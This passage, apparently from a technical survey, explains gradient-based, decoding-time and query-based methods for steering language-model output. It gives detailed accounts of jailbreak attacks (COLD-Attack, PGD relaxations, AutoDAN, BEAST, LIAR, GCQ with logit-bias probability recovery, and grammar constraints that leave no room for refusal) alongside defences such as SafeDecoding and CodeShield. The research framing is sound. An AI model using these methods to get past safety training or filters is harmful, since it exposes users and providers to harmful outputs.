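The gradient ∇E gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, η is the step size, and ε(n) is random noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient descent, which tends to settle in the nearest low point even if there are lower ones elsewhere. The noise can move the sequence out of a poor low point.

This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, samples sequences as well as minimizing their energy. With the right noise and step sizes and enough steps, it produces each sequence with a probability proportional to exp(−E), so a sequence with energy 1 would appear about 7.4 times as often as one with energy 3. Sampling is useful for writing because many different sentences may be acceptable. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and reduced the noise in stages from 1 to 0.01, so that the program explored widely at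 first and refined the result later. A run of that length only approximates the ideal distribution.

Picking the highest-scoring token at every position often gives clumsy text, because the other requirements compete with fluency. COLD therefore works from left to right, using the language model to find the k most likely next tokens and picking the one with the highest score in the optimized sequence. Suppose the text so far is "I was going to buy", and the optimized scores are 5.1 for "heel" and 4.8 for "heels". If only "heels" is among the k tokens, COLD picks "heels" despite its lower score. For some tasks, COLD also adds the required keywords to the candidates.

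Qin and colleagues set k to 2 or 5. When they raised k from 2 to 100, raters' grammar scores fell from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5, while overall coherence barely changed.

COLD was tested with GPT-2 XL on three writing tasks. The first was to write a sentence connecting the beginning of a story to its end. In one story, someone bought red shoes but ended up with a white pair with no heels, and COLD wrote "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock." Raters gave COLD's stories 2.96 out of 5 for coherence. An earlier gradient method, DeLorean, scored 2.87, and GPT-2 scored 2.70 when it continued the beginning without being given the end.

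The second task was to change an event in a story and rewrite the ending to fit, with as few edits as possible. COLD scored 2.12 out of 3 for coherence and DeLorean 1.92, and the two scored nearly the same for preserving the original details. The third task was to write a sentence containing a given set of words. COLD included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search designed for this task. Raters found COLD's sentences less fluent, scoring them 2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for NeuroLogic's.

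These gains are modest. COLD's main advantage was that a user could switch tasks by changing the terms of the energy function, which also made the method easy to turn into an attack. In its ethics statement, the paper notes that people could misuse text generation to produce toxic or false text, and presents controls like COLD as a possible remedy.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) applies Langevin dynamics to token embeddings instead of vocabulary scores. Its method, MuCoLa, needs much less memory for a long text, because GPT-2 Large has about 50,000 tokens but only 1,280 numbers in each embedding. MuCoLa also replaces fixed weights with thresholds. A user can require, for example, that a classifier rate the text less than 10% likely to be toxic. The weight on that requirement grows while the text violates it and shrinks towards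 zero once the text complies, leaving only the language model's probabilities to guide the sampling. The tests included avoiding toxic text, controlling sentiment and including keywords.

MuCoLa moves every vector to the nearest real token after each step. When Kumar and colleagues left this out of early experiments, most of the low-energy results were garbled text. They call these adversarial solutions, meaning inputs that score well by exploiting the model's weaknesses. An attacker looks for the same kind of solution that someone trying to write a pleasant review needs to avoid.

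The noise in MuCoLa does not guarantee exact samples. The usual remedy is to accept or reject each step with a calculated probability. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) found that calculating this probability for MuCoLa involves an intractable integral, and proposed new samplers instead.

### One more energy term

COLD-Attack keeps COLD's Langevin update and guided conversion, and adds a term for a successful attack:

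E(attack) = −log p(z | x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the text that the search controls, and z is the target string. This is the loss that GCG lowers. To produce a fluent suffix, Guo and colleagues add this term to COLD's fluency term and reverse the effect of COLD's phrase-matching function so that it discourages refusal phrases. The rewording task also needed a similarity term that compares average embeddings instead of shared words.

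Fluent suffixes were tested on 50 harmful requests and four open chat models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether the responses actually carried out the requests. The table gives the judged success rates, with perplexity in the last two columns.

| Model | Request alone | PEZ | GBDA | GCG | COLD-Attack | Perplexity, GCG | Perplexity, COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
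| Vicuna | 30% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 86% | 822 | 33 |
| Guanaco | 26% | 22% | 12% | 84% | 84% | 407 | 31 |
| Mistral | 4% | 6% | 18% | 42% | 90% | 814 | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 68% | 66% | 5,740 | 25 |

On Llama 2, COLD-Attack succeeded on 33 requests (66%) and GCG on 34 (68%), so the two were about equally successful. COLD-Attack's suffixes were far more fluent, which matters against defenders who filter by perplexity. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG cut its perplexity on Llama 2 only to 1,142, and its judged success fell to 28%.

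GCG may have scored low on Mistral partly because of when its search stopped. The program ended each search as soon as a response contained no refusal phrase. GCG met that criterion on all 50 requests, but GPT-4 counted only 21 of the responses as real successes.

The rewording task roughly shows how much the added term contributes. Llama 2 complied with 4% of the requests in their original wording, and with the same share when GPT-4 reworded them without searching for a successful attack. It complied with 74% of the requests as reworded by COLD-Attack. GPT-4's versions were about as close in meaning to the originals as COLD-Attack's, so rewording alone does not explain the difference.

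COLD-Attack was also faster than GCG. On one Nvidia V100, a 2017 data-centre GPU, it took an average of about 20 minutes per request across the models, compared with 3.2 hours for GCG. On Llama 2 alone, COLD-Attack took 15 minutes and GCG about 3.9 hours. COLD-Attack ran 2,000 steps on eight sequences at once, while GCG used its usual 500 steps and 512 candidates. PEZ and GBDA took only about eight minutes but seldom worked.

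### Why early relaxations failed on chat models

On Vicuna, requests succeeded less often with a suffix from PEZ or GBDA than with no suffix. GBDA had worked well on classifiers, but they were probably an easier problem because any wrong label counts as a success. A jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer, and if few texts produce it, a promising blend is less likely to be close to one that does.

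Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that a low temperature in GBDA makes each random draw look almost like a real token, but nothing pushes the underlying probabilities towards a single choice. The search can therefore end with probability still spread over many tokens at each position.

If the probabilities come from softmax, pushing them towards a single choice also means that the search can hardly bring back a token it has nearly ruled out. Hu, Yu and colleagues show in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) that the gradient for a token's score is proportional to that token's current probability. Other things being equal, a token with a probability of 0.00001 gets an adjustment 50,000 times smaller than one with a probability of 0.5.

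COLD-Attack also uses softmax, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Its noise may help by raising scores that the gradient would leave unchanged. Its guided conversion also chooses from tokens that fit the context, whereas rounding each position separately ignores the others.

Geisler and colleagues dropped softmax and adjusted the probabilities directly, using projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. A gradient step can leave numbers that do not add up to 1, so the program moves them to the nearest valid set of probabilities. It subtracts the same amount from each number and sets any negative results to zero. If a step gives three tokens the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, the correction subtracts 0.15 and leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A later gradient step can bring the third token back.

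A further correction limits how evenly probability can be spread across the tokens at a position. It uses the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is zero for a single token and 0.455 for the split of 0.65 and 0.35. A limit of 0.3 would change that split to about 0.82 and 0.18. At every step, the program converts the numbers to tokens, measures the true loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far.

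Within 60 seconds of computing per request on Vicuna, the method succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. These figures come from matching refusal phrases, a looser test than GPT-4's judgement. They also rely on running 25 requests in parallel and dividing the time among them. In one example, the corrections reduced the number of possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about ten.

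Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the new relaxation. The limit on sharing lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard errors. They also report that the search sometimes took many steps to find a better real text, and that good texts remained much harder to find than good blends.

Hu and colleagues change the limit as the search progresses. They found that optimizing freely and rounding at the end made the loss jump, so their program gradually reduces the number of tokens that can share a position:

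S = exp(number of target tokens the model gets wrong)

S is the average number of tokens allowed at each position. When the model gets three tokens of the target string wrong, S is about 20. With one wrong, S is 2.7, and with none wrong it is 1, so each position holds a single real token. The search has the most freedom when it is far from a solution, and the gap between its inputs and real tokens closes as it approaches a solution.

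On Llama 2, this schedule succeeded on 96.2% of 520 harmful requests, as scored by a classifier, while fixed limits of one, two and three tokens succeeded on 29.0%, 62.3% and 0%. GCG succeeded on 53.8% with a slightly larger compute budget. On Vicuna, fixed limits of two and three tokens worked almost as well as the schedule, which suggests that careful conversion matters most when the target is hard to attack.

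Relaxation still had trouble with the last few tokens. On the harder task of making Llama 2 produce an exact string, the new method succeeded 32.6% of the time and GCG 41.3%. When Hu and colleagues ran the relaxation first and then used GCG to improve its best result for up to 100 steps, the success rate rose to 75.4%, with about two-thirds of GCG's usual compute. The relaxation seems to be good at finding a promising region, and single-token swaps at correcting the tokens that are still wrong.

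The timings in these papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues found that GCG took an average of 20.6 minutes per request on Llama 2 and their own method took 11.1 minutes, both on an A100, the V100's successor. Guo and colleagues reported 235 minutes for GCG on the same model. Different hardware, code and stopping rules could all contribute to the gap, so the tenfold speed-up that Guo and colleagues found for COLD-Attack may not hold in other setups.

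### The same update used for safer answers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, use the Langevin update to make a model's answers safer and more accurate without retraining it. Their method, SEA, starts with an answer from the model and adjusts its scores to lower this energy:

E(y) = −log p(y | x) − α r(x, y)

Here x is the user's request, y is the answer, and r is the score from a reward model, a model that predicts preferences, like those used in safety training. The weight α sets how much the reward counts. The first term keeps the answer close to what the original model would write, much like COLD's fluency term. To narrow the conversion gap, SEA feeds real tokens through the models to compute the energy and uses the smooth softmax version only for the gradients.

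The safety test used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the source of Guo and colleagues' 50 requests. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training, 66.0% of the ordinary answers were harmful. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward cut this to 43.9%, and SEA cut it to 5.6%. Without the random noise, SEA's figure was 6.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the noise. A similar model with instruction training left little room for improvement, since only 0.8% of its ordinary answers were harmful.

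SEA also raised the instruction-trained model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 32% to 58%, about the same as choosing the best of 64 answers. On harder competition problems, SEA raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32%, while choosing the best of 64 lowered it to 16%. Yuan and colleagues attribute SEA's advantage to the reward model's gradients, which can lead to answers the original model would rarely produce. On an eight-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of SEA took 9.2 seconds per answer, compared with 7.3 seconds for generating and ranking 64 answers.

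## Steering text as it is generated

COLD and SEA revise a whole text at once. Most tools for controlling a model's output instead work during generation, adjusting the choice of each token and then moving on to the next. This usually takes much less computation, but an early token can commit the text to a bad ending before any check detects the problem.

### Masks and formats

A program that reads a model's output often needs it in a fixed data format, such as JSON, and one missing bracket can make the whole reply unusable. A mask prevents this by setting the probability of every invalid token to zero, then scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the format doesn't allow the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

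OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how a hosted service does this. The service converts a developer's description of the format into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can express nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the rest. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field's name. On OpenAI's test of complex formats, a GPT-4o model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the mask added. The mask guarantees only the format, so the values in the fields can still be wrong.

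Much of the engineering difficulty comes from a mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may hold a fragment of a symbol or span several symbols. The program therefore can't simply look up the next symbol in the grammar. Newer software handles the mismatch quickly, and with the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a model generates text almost as fast as it would without a mask.

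A subtler problem is that a mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid text, but not how likely that is. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grammar for five-digit binary strings. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a model that assigns every five-digit string the same probability. Discarding the invalid strings would give each of the 17 valid ones a probability of 1/17. With a mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0, so 00000 appears half the time.

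Masking out tokens that a grammar forbids can stop a model from following its instructions. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without the mask, but only 30% of the time with it.

To remove the distortion, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model's own continuation will be valid. Calculating that chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues estimate it by sampling repeatedly and lowering the estimate for any opening that leads mostly to invalid text. Their estimates converge on the right values, but Özgü and colleagues found the method up to 20 times slower than plain masking.

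Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict the chance from information the masking software already tracks. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer in KL divergence to the correct one than masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete outputs.

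### When the format excludes a refusal

Requiring a model's output to follow a strict format may leave it no way to refuse. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) constrained the output of ten models with benign programming-language grammars. This raised the attack success rate by more than 30 percentage points on average. They attribute the increase to safety training that teaches models to refuse in ordinary sentences, which the grammars forbid.

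Correcting the mask's distortion would not solve this. The user has asked only for texts that fit the grammar, so if a model assigns 99.9% of its probability to refusals that don't fit, even a perfectly accurate method has to discard that share and scale up the remaining 0.1%.

One remedy is to let the model break the required format when it refuses an unsafe request. OpenAI's 2024 service allows this and reports the refusal in a separate field. Zhang and colleagues still found that hosted models were vulnerable through interfaces that accept a user's own grammar. The attack success rate rose by more than 40 percentage points on average across the commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.

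The same paper also proposes a defence, CodeShield, which trains the model to prefer a normal refusal when it can write one, and otherwise harmless code unrelated to the request. The training examples vary widely, because an attacker could rule out a single fixed response by narrowing the grammar. With CodeShield, the attack succeeded less often than plain requests did without it, and scores on ordinary programming tests fell only slightly.

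### Predicting how the text will end

A mask can enforce only rules that a program can check exactly. For a property such as formality, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use a classifier to adjust the probabilities instead:

P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) × P(a | x, v)

Here x is the text so far, v is a possible next token and a is the wanted property. The last factor is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the property if v comes next. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the products to add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule, and it has the same form as the ideal correction to a mask, with "formal" in place of "valid".

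Suppose a model is about to write the first word of an email that should be formal:

| Token | Model's probability | Classifier's score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "Dear" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| "Good" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

"Hey" has gone from the most likely word to the least likely, but it remains possible because an email that starts with "Hey" may still turn out to be formal.

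The classifier learns from unfinished texts labelled by how the finished versions turned out, so it can favour words that prepare for later ones. In one test, FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

FUDGE's lines had the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the unmodified model. The automatic checker was narrow, though, and passed only 45% of Shakespeare's couplets. FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired property, because the classifier makes mistakes and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

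Several safety methods use the same idea with "safe" as the property. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists some that use reward models or similar scorers to change the choice of tokens. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues object that such methods often alter answers that would have been safe anyway. Their method removes every token whose predicted safety falls below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If the scores in the email example measured safety and c were 0.4, the method would remove "Hey", and the probabilities of the other two words would rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

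They also prove a limit on unnecessary interventions. If the safety predictions are exact, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most:

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over cases in which it answers safely. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.1, the filter disturbs at most 1.2% of safe answers. If a jailbreak lowers p to 0.1, the limit is 100%, so the proof gives no guarantee for the few safe answers that remain. Real predictions are inexact and can break the guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues also describe how to set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

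The attack in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, applies almost the same calculation to the prompt. It writes a trigger from left to right, scoring each possible token v by:

log p(v | text so far) + w × log p(target string | text so far, v)

The first term keeps the trigger readable, and the second raises the probability of the target string. With w = 1, the sum is the logarithm of FUDGE's product, with the target string's probability in place of the classifier's score. Unlike FUDGE's classifier, the second term does not account for later tokens, because it scores the trigger as if it ended at v.

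Adding the two terms also adjusts their balance automatically. After "kum", almost the only readable continuation is "quat", so the first term determines the choice. Where many words would read well, the second term determines which one is picked. Testing the whole vocabulary exactly would take too long, so the program first makes a shortlist using gradients, as GCG does. Zhu and colleagues report that the resulting triggers had lower perplexity than typical user prompts, so they get past a perplexity filter. A different group's attack, also called AutoDAN, uses an evolutionary search instead.

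### Combining several models

A second language model can take the classifier's place. In one version, which Einbinder and colleagues describe, a small "expert" model shows the wanted behaviour and an "anti-expert" shows the unwanted behaviour. The program adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logits:

z(new) = z(main) + α × [z(expert) − z(anti-expert)]

The weight α sets the strength of the steering. If α is 1 and the expert's logit for "Dear" is 1 higher than the anti-expert's, the probability of "Dear" relative to a word on which the two agree rises by a factor of about 2.7.

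Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, use a similar combination against jailbreaks. They noticed that even when an attack succeeds, words that begin a refusal often remain among the most likely first tokens. To raise their probability, they fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful queries, then combine the two models' probabilities:

P(new) = P(original) + α × [P(copy) − P(original)]

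Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the copy gives them 0.4 and 0.3. With α = 2, the resulting scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so "Sorry" ranks higher even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability. On a harmless question the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little.

Xu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first few tokens, since an answer that begins by agreeing usually continues that way. This also saves computation and makes the model less likely to be overcautious. In tests on five open models against six kinds of attack, their method outperformed six other defences. SafeInfer, a method in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), adds a safety vector to the model's activations before combining distributions.

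Someone who controls the logits can also steer the model towards agreeing to a request instead of refusing it. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that trains a small extra network to select unsafe tokens from the target's logits. Such attacks need no trigger, so filters for strange prompts won't detect them. But they may add little to the risk from open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can also weaken the refusals by fine-tuning.

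### Keeping several drafts

Beam search reduces the risk of committing to a bad opening by keeping several partial texts. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "The" 0.4, and the best next word has a probability of 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "The". Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces a two-word text with a probability of 0.30. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds the better text, which has a probability of 0.36. Speech recognition and machine translation have long used beam search, as *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) notes.

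*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses beam search to build triggers. At each step, its attack, BEAST, samples several possible next tokens for each draft from the target model's predictions, then keeps the extended drafts with the lowest loss on the target string. With ten drafts and ten sampled tokens for each, it would test 100 candidates per step. Sampling from the model's predictions keeps the trigger fairly readable. The search needs no gradients, but unlike GCG, it can't replace earlier tokens.

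With one minute per request on a single GPU, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B, while the best alternative reached 46%. With ten seconds, BEAST reached 66%. These figures come from searching the replies for refusal phrases, so they probably overstate how many answers were harmful. *ADAPT* (2026) also considers a simplified version of this search for interpretability research, where the goal is to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.

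Sequential Monte Carlo steering also keeps several drafts, but it aims to sample texts with the right probabilities instead of finding the single best one. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it for language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it for tasks such as writing code. The program repeats three operations:

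1. Extend every draft by one token, using a mask.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed, and by the result of any slower check, such as running the unfinished code.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of drafts in proportion to weight, so that strong drafts multiply and weak ones disappear.

The weights correct the distortion in the binary-string example. After an initial 0, the mask allows only one of two equally likely digits at each of the four remaining steps, so the draft's weight halves four times, to 1/16. A draft that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1. Half the drafts start with 0 and half with 1, so 00000 has a (1/16) / (1/16 + 1) = 1/17 share of the total weight.

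In tests on data science code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design, this method let small open models outperform models more than eight times larger. It also did better than methods that check only finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many drafts. Loula and colleagues suggest, among other checks, a critique by another language model, which could also judge safety. According to Xu and colleagues, a related defence called RAIN has a model evaluate its own output and rewind when necessary.

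### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-n sampling generates n complete answers with an unmodified decoder, scores each with a reward model and keeps the best. Loula and colleagues point out that this wastes computation on answers that a check could have rejected early. But the method works with any model that can answer the same prompt repeatedly.

The usual measure of how far best-of-n moves a model from its original behaviour is the KL divergence, in units called nats when the logarithms are natural. Many papers give it as:

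log n − (n − 1) / n

For n = 100, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It follows from ranking the answers. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that rank below a particular answer. That answer is selected if the other n − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n answers could be the one selected. Selection therefore multiplies the answer's probability by about n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is log n − (n − 1)/n.

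*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model would rarely write the same answer twice in n attempts, as is usual for long answers.

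The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. But small drift does not guarantee improvement. In the competition-maths test by Yuan and colleagues, choosing the best of 64 answers reduced accuracy, even though the drift was at most 3.2 nats.

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, use best-of-n to get past safety training. In their attack, LIAR, the small model GPT-2 writes many possible continuations of a harmful request, and the attacker sends them to the target and keeps one that gets an unsafe reply. The reward is for that unsafe reply, and the drafts are prompts instead of answers. Under the same drift bound, choosing among 100 continuations moves the prompts at most 3.6 nats from GPT-2's ordinary writing, which helps explain why they read naturally.

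Averaged over six target models, LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100. GCG succeeded on 86% with a single suffix, but took about 15 minutes to find it. LIAR wrote each continuation in 0.08 seconds, not counting the target's time to reply. Its average perplexity was 2, compared with about 95,000 for GCG. The main targets were older open models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

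Beetham and colleagues also state a theorem that LIAR's shortfall from the best possible prompt writer is at most the KL divergence between that writer and GPT-2, divided by n − 1. The divergence is large when GPT-2 would rarely write the prompts that work, so the bound is looser against a well-protected model. The theorem can't hold for every scaling of the reward, because doubling the reward doubles the shortfall without changing the bound.

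### Who controls the decoder

Many of these methods require access that users of hosted models lack.

| Method | What the user needs | Use on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mask | Control of token choice | Only if the provider offers it |
| FUDGE, safety filters, sequential Monte Carlo, logit combination | Next-token probabilities and control of token choice | Usually only by the provider |
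| Best-of-n | Repeated answers and a way to score them | Yes |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities and the target string's probability | Usually through a surrogate |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | Gradients | Only through a surrogate |
| LIAR | Replies to prompts | Yes |

Providers can change which steering methods are available to users. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that users could not apply masks to OpenAI's models because the service withheld the full next-token distribution. A year later, OpenAI was applying masks on its own servers, which gave users limited control over decoding without revealing the logits. This control is also why format constraints can be a weak point on hosted models.

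Defenders can enforce safety-guided decoding only where they control the decoder. A provider can run a safety filter on every reply its service gives, and users can't switch it off, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), decoding-time defences also often add computation, make answers less useful and carry over poorly from one model to another.

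Attacks that search for a trigger need special access to a model only during the search, so an attacker can run the search on a surrogate instead of the hosted model.

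## Searching without gradients

A searcher can also work on a hosted model directly, using only a score for each attempt. The score may be the probability of a target string, the share of test questions the model gets right, or a rating from a judge. Without gradients to indicate which changes will help, results depend heavily on how the searcher chooses what to try next.

### The four-step loop

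Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: write new candidate texts.
2. Score: try them on the target and measure the result.
3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: use the results to change what comes next.

"The Attacker Moves Second" describes a loop of four steps, propose, score, select and update (PSSU), and reports breaking 12 published defences with several versions of it. GCG follows the same loop: it proposes token swaps using the gradient, scores them by running the model, selects the one with the lowest loss and updates the suffix.

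People can also search without gradients, by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to trick AI agents with prompt injections. Participants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and received an automatic verdict. They then picked out the attempts that had worked and edited them. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people kept shortening texts that already worked.

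The loop describes almost any trial and error, so we can't use it to predict which search will succeed. The methods differ most in how they make proposals.

### Random and genetic search

The simplest method replaces one token with a random one from the vocabulary, keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise undoes it. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that this is more efficient than it sounds, because the gradient is a weak guide and GCG has to test its candidates anyway. Their version first tries one random replacement at every position, then uses its remaining tests on the position where the loss fell most. On Vicuna-7B it outperformed the original GCG by about 30%, and Ben-Tov and Sharif later found that another random search performed as well as GCG.

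A genetic algorithm keeps a population of texts instead of one. In each generation, it scores each text, picks good ones as parents, joins part of one parent to part of another (crossover), and makes a few random changes (mutation). Crossing "ripe yellow market" with "sour small citrus" might give "ripe small citrus", and a mutation might then give "rare small citrus". *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes an early genetic search for universal jailbreak prompts and notes that some of its results were unreadable and probably easy to block.

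Random proposals need many tests, which cost money on a hosted model. Hayase and colleagues reduce this cost with a surrogate model. Their main attack, GCQ, keeps a list of the 128 best prompts so far. At each step it takes the best one and makes 8,192 random one-token changes to it. The surrogate computes the loss for all of the changed prompts, and only the 32 with the lowest loss go to the target. Their losses on the target determine which prompts stay on the list.

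The surrogate only has to be good enough to shortlist candidates. When Hayase and colleagues searched on Vicuna-13B alone and tried the results on Vicuna-7B, they never got the exact string they wanted. When they used the same surrogate to screen candidates and then queried the target, they succeeded 38.8% of the time. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a hosted OpenAI model, they used a surrogate with no safety training and obtained 86.0% of 574 harmful strings for at most 20 cents each. Much of this success came from a well-chosen starting text, which produced 28% of the strings before any search. From random starting texts, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

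GCQ also needs the probability of the target string, which OpenAI did not report directly. The service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any logit. A large enough bias b lifts a token into the top five with an inflated probability q, and the true probability is:

p = q / (eᵇ(1 − q) + q)

With a bias of 6.9, for example, a token with a true probability of 0.001 is reported at about 0.5. In March 2024 OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the reported list. According to Hayase and colleagues, the attack was still possible as of May 2024, but much more expensive.

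### Asking a model for better instructions

A language model can propose a whole new instruction, unlike random swaps, which are made without regard to meaning. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this approach, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A model writes candidate instructions, the program scores each one on the task, and the model then rewords the best. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

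*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, which, unlike APE, gives the model the scores of earlier instructions. At each step, the prompt contains the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, plus three example problems, and the model generates eight new instructions. On grade-school maths problems, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It raised the accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a Google model, to 80.2%, from 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step."

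OPRO's default run of 200 steps produces 1,600 instructions. Testing each on about 260 problems requires more than 400,000 answers, although good instructions often turned up early. Yang and colleagues also asked for 50 instructions at once, showing the model only the starting instruction and its score. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which had a test accuracy of 60.8%. OPRO found one that reached 76.3% within six steps, or at most 48 proposals.

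Testing is necessary because the effects of small changes in wording are hard to predict. The prompt "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but combining it with the step-by-step instruction gave 49.4%, lower than either prompt alone.

A score alone shows that an instruction did badly but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposing model much more information. The program runs the current prompt on a few training examples and collects the task model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message. The proposing model uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, the program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

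The program can continue from a prompt with a low average if that prompt solves a problem the others don't. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1 and 2, prompt B solves only problem 3, and prompt C solves only problem 1. The program drops C because A solves problem 1 as well as problem 2, and keeps B because only B solves problem 3. It then picks between A and B in proportion to the number of problems each leads on, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the prompt with the best average and 5.1 for beam search.

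Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
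| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, a maths contest | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

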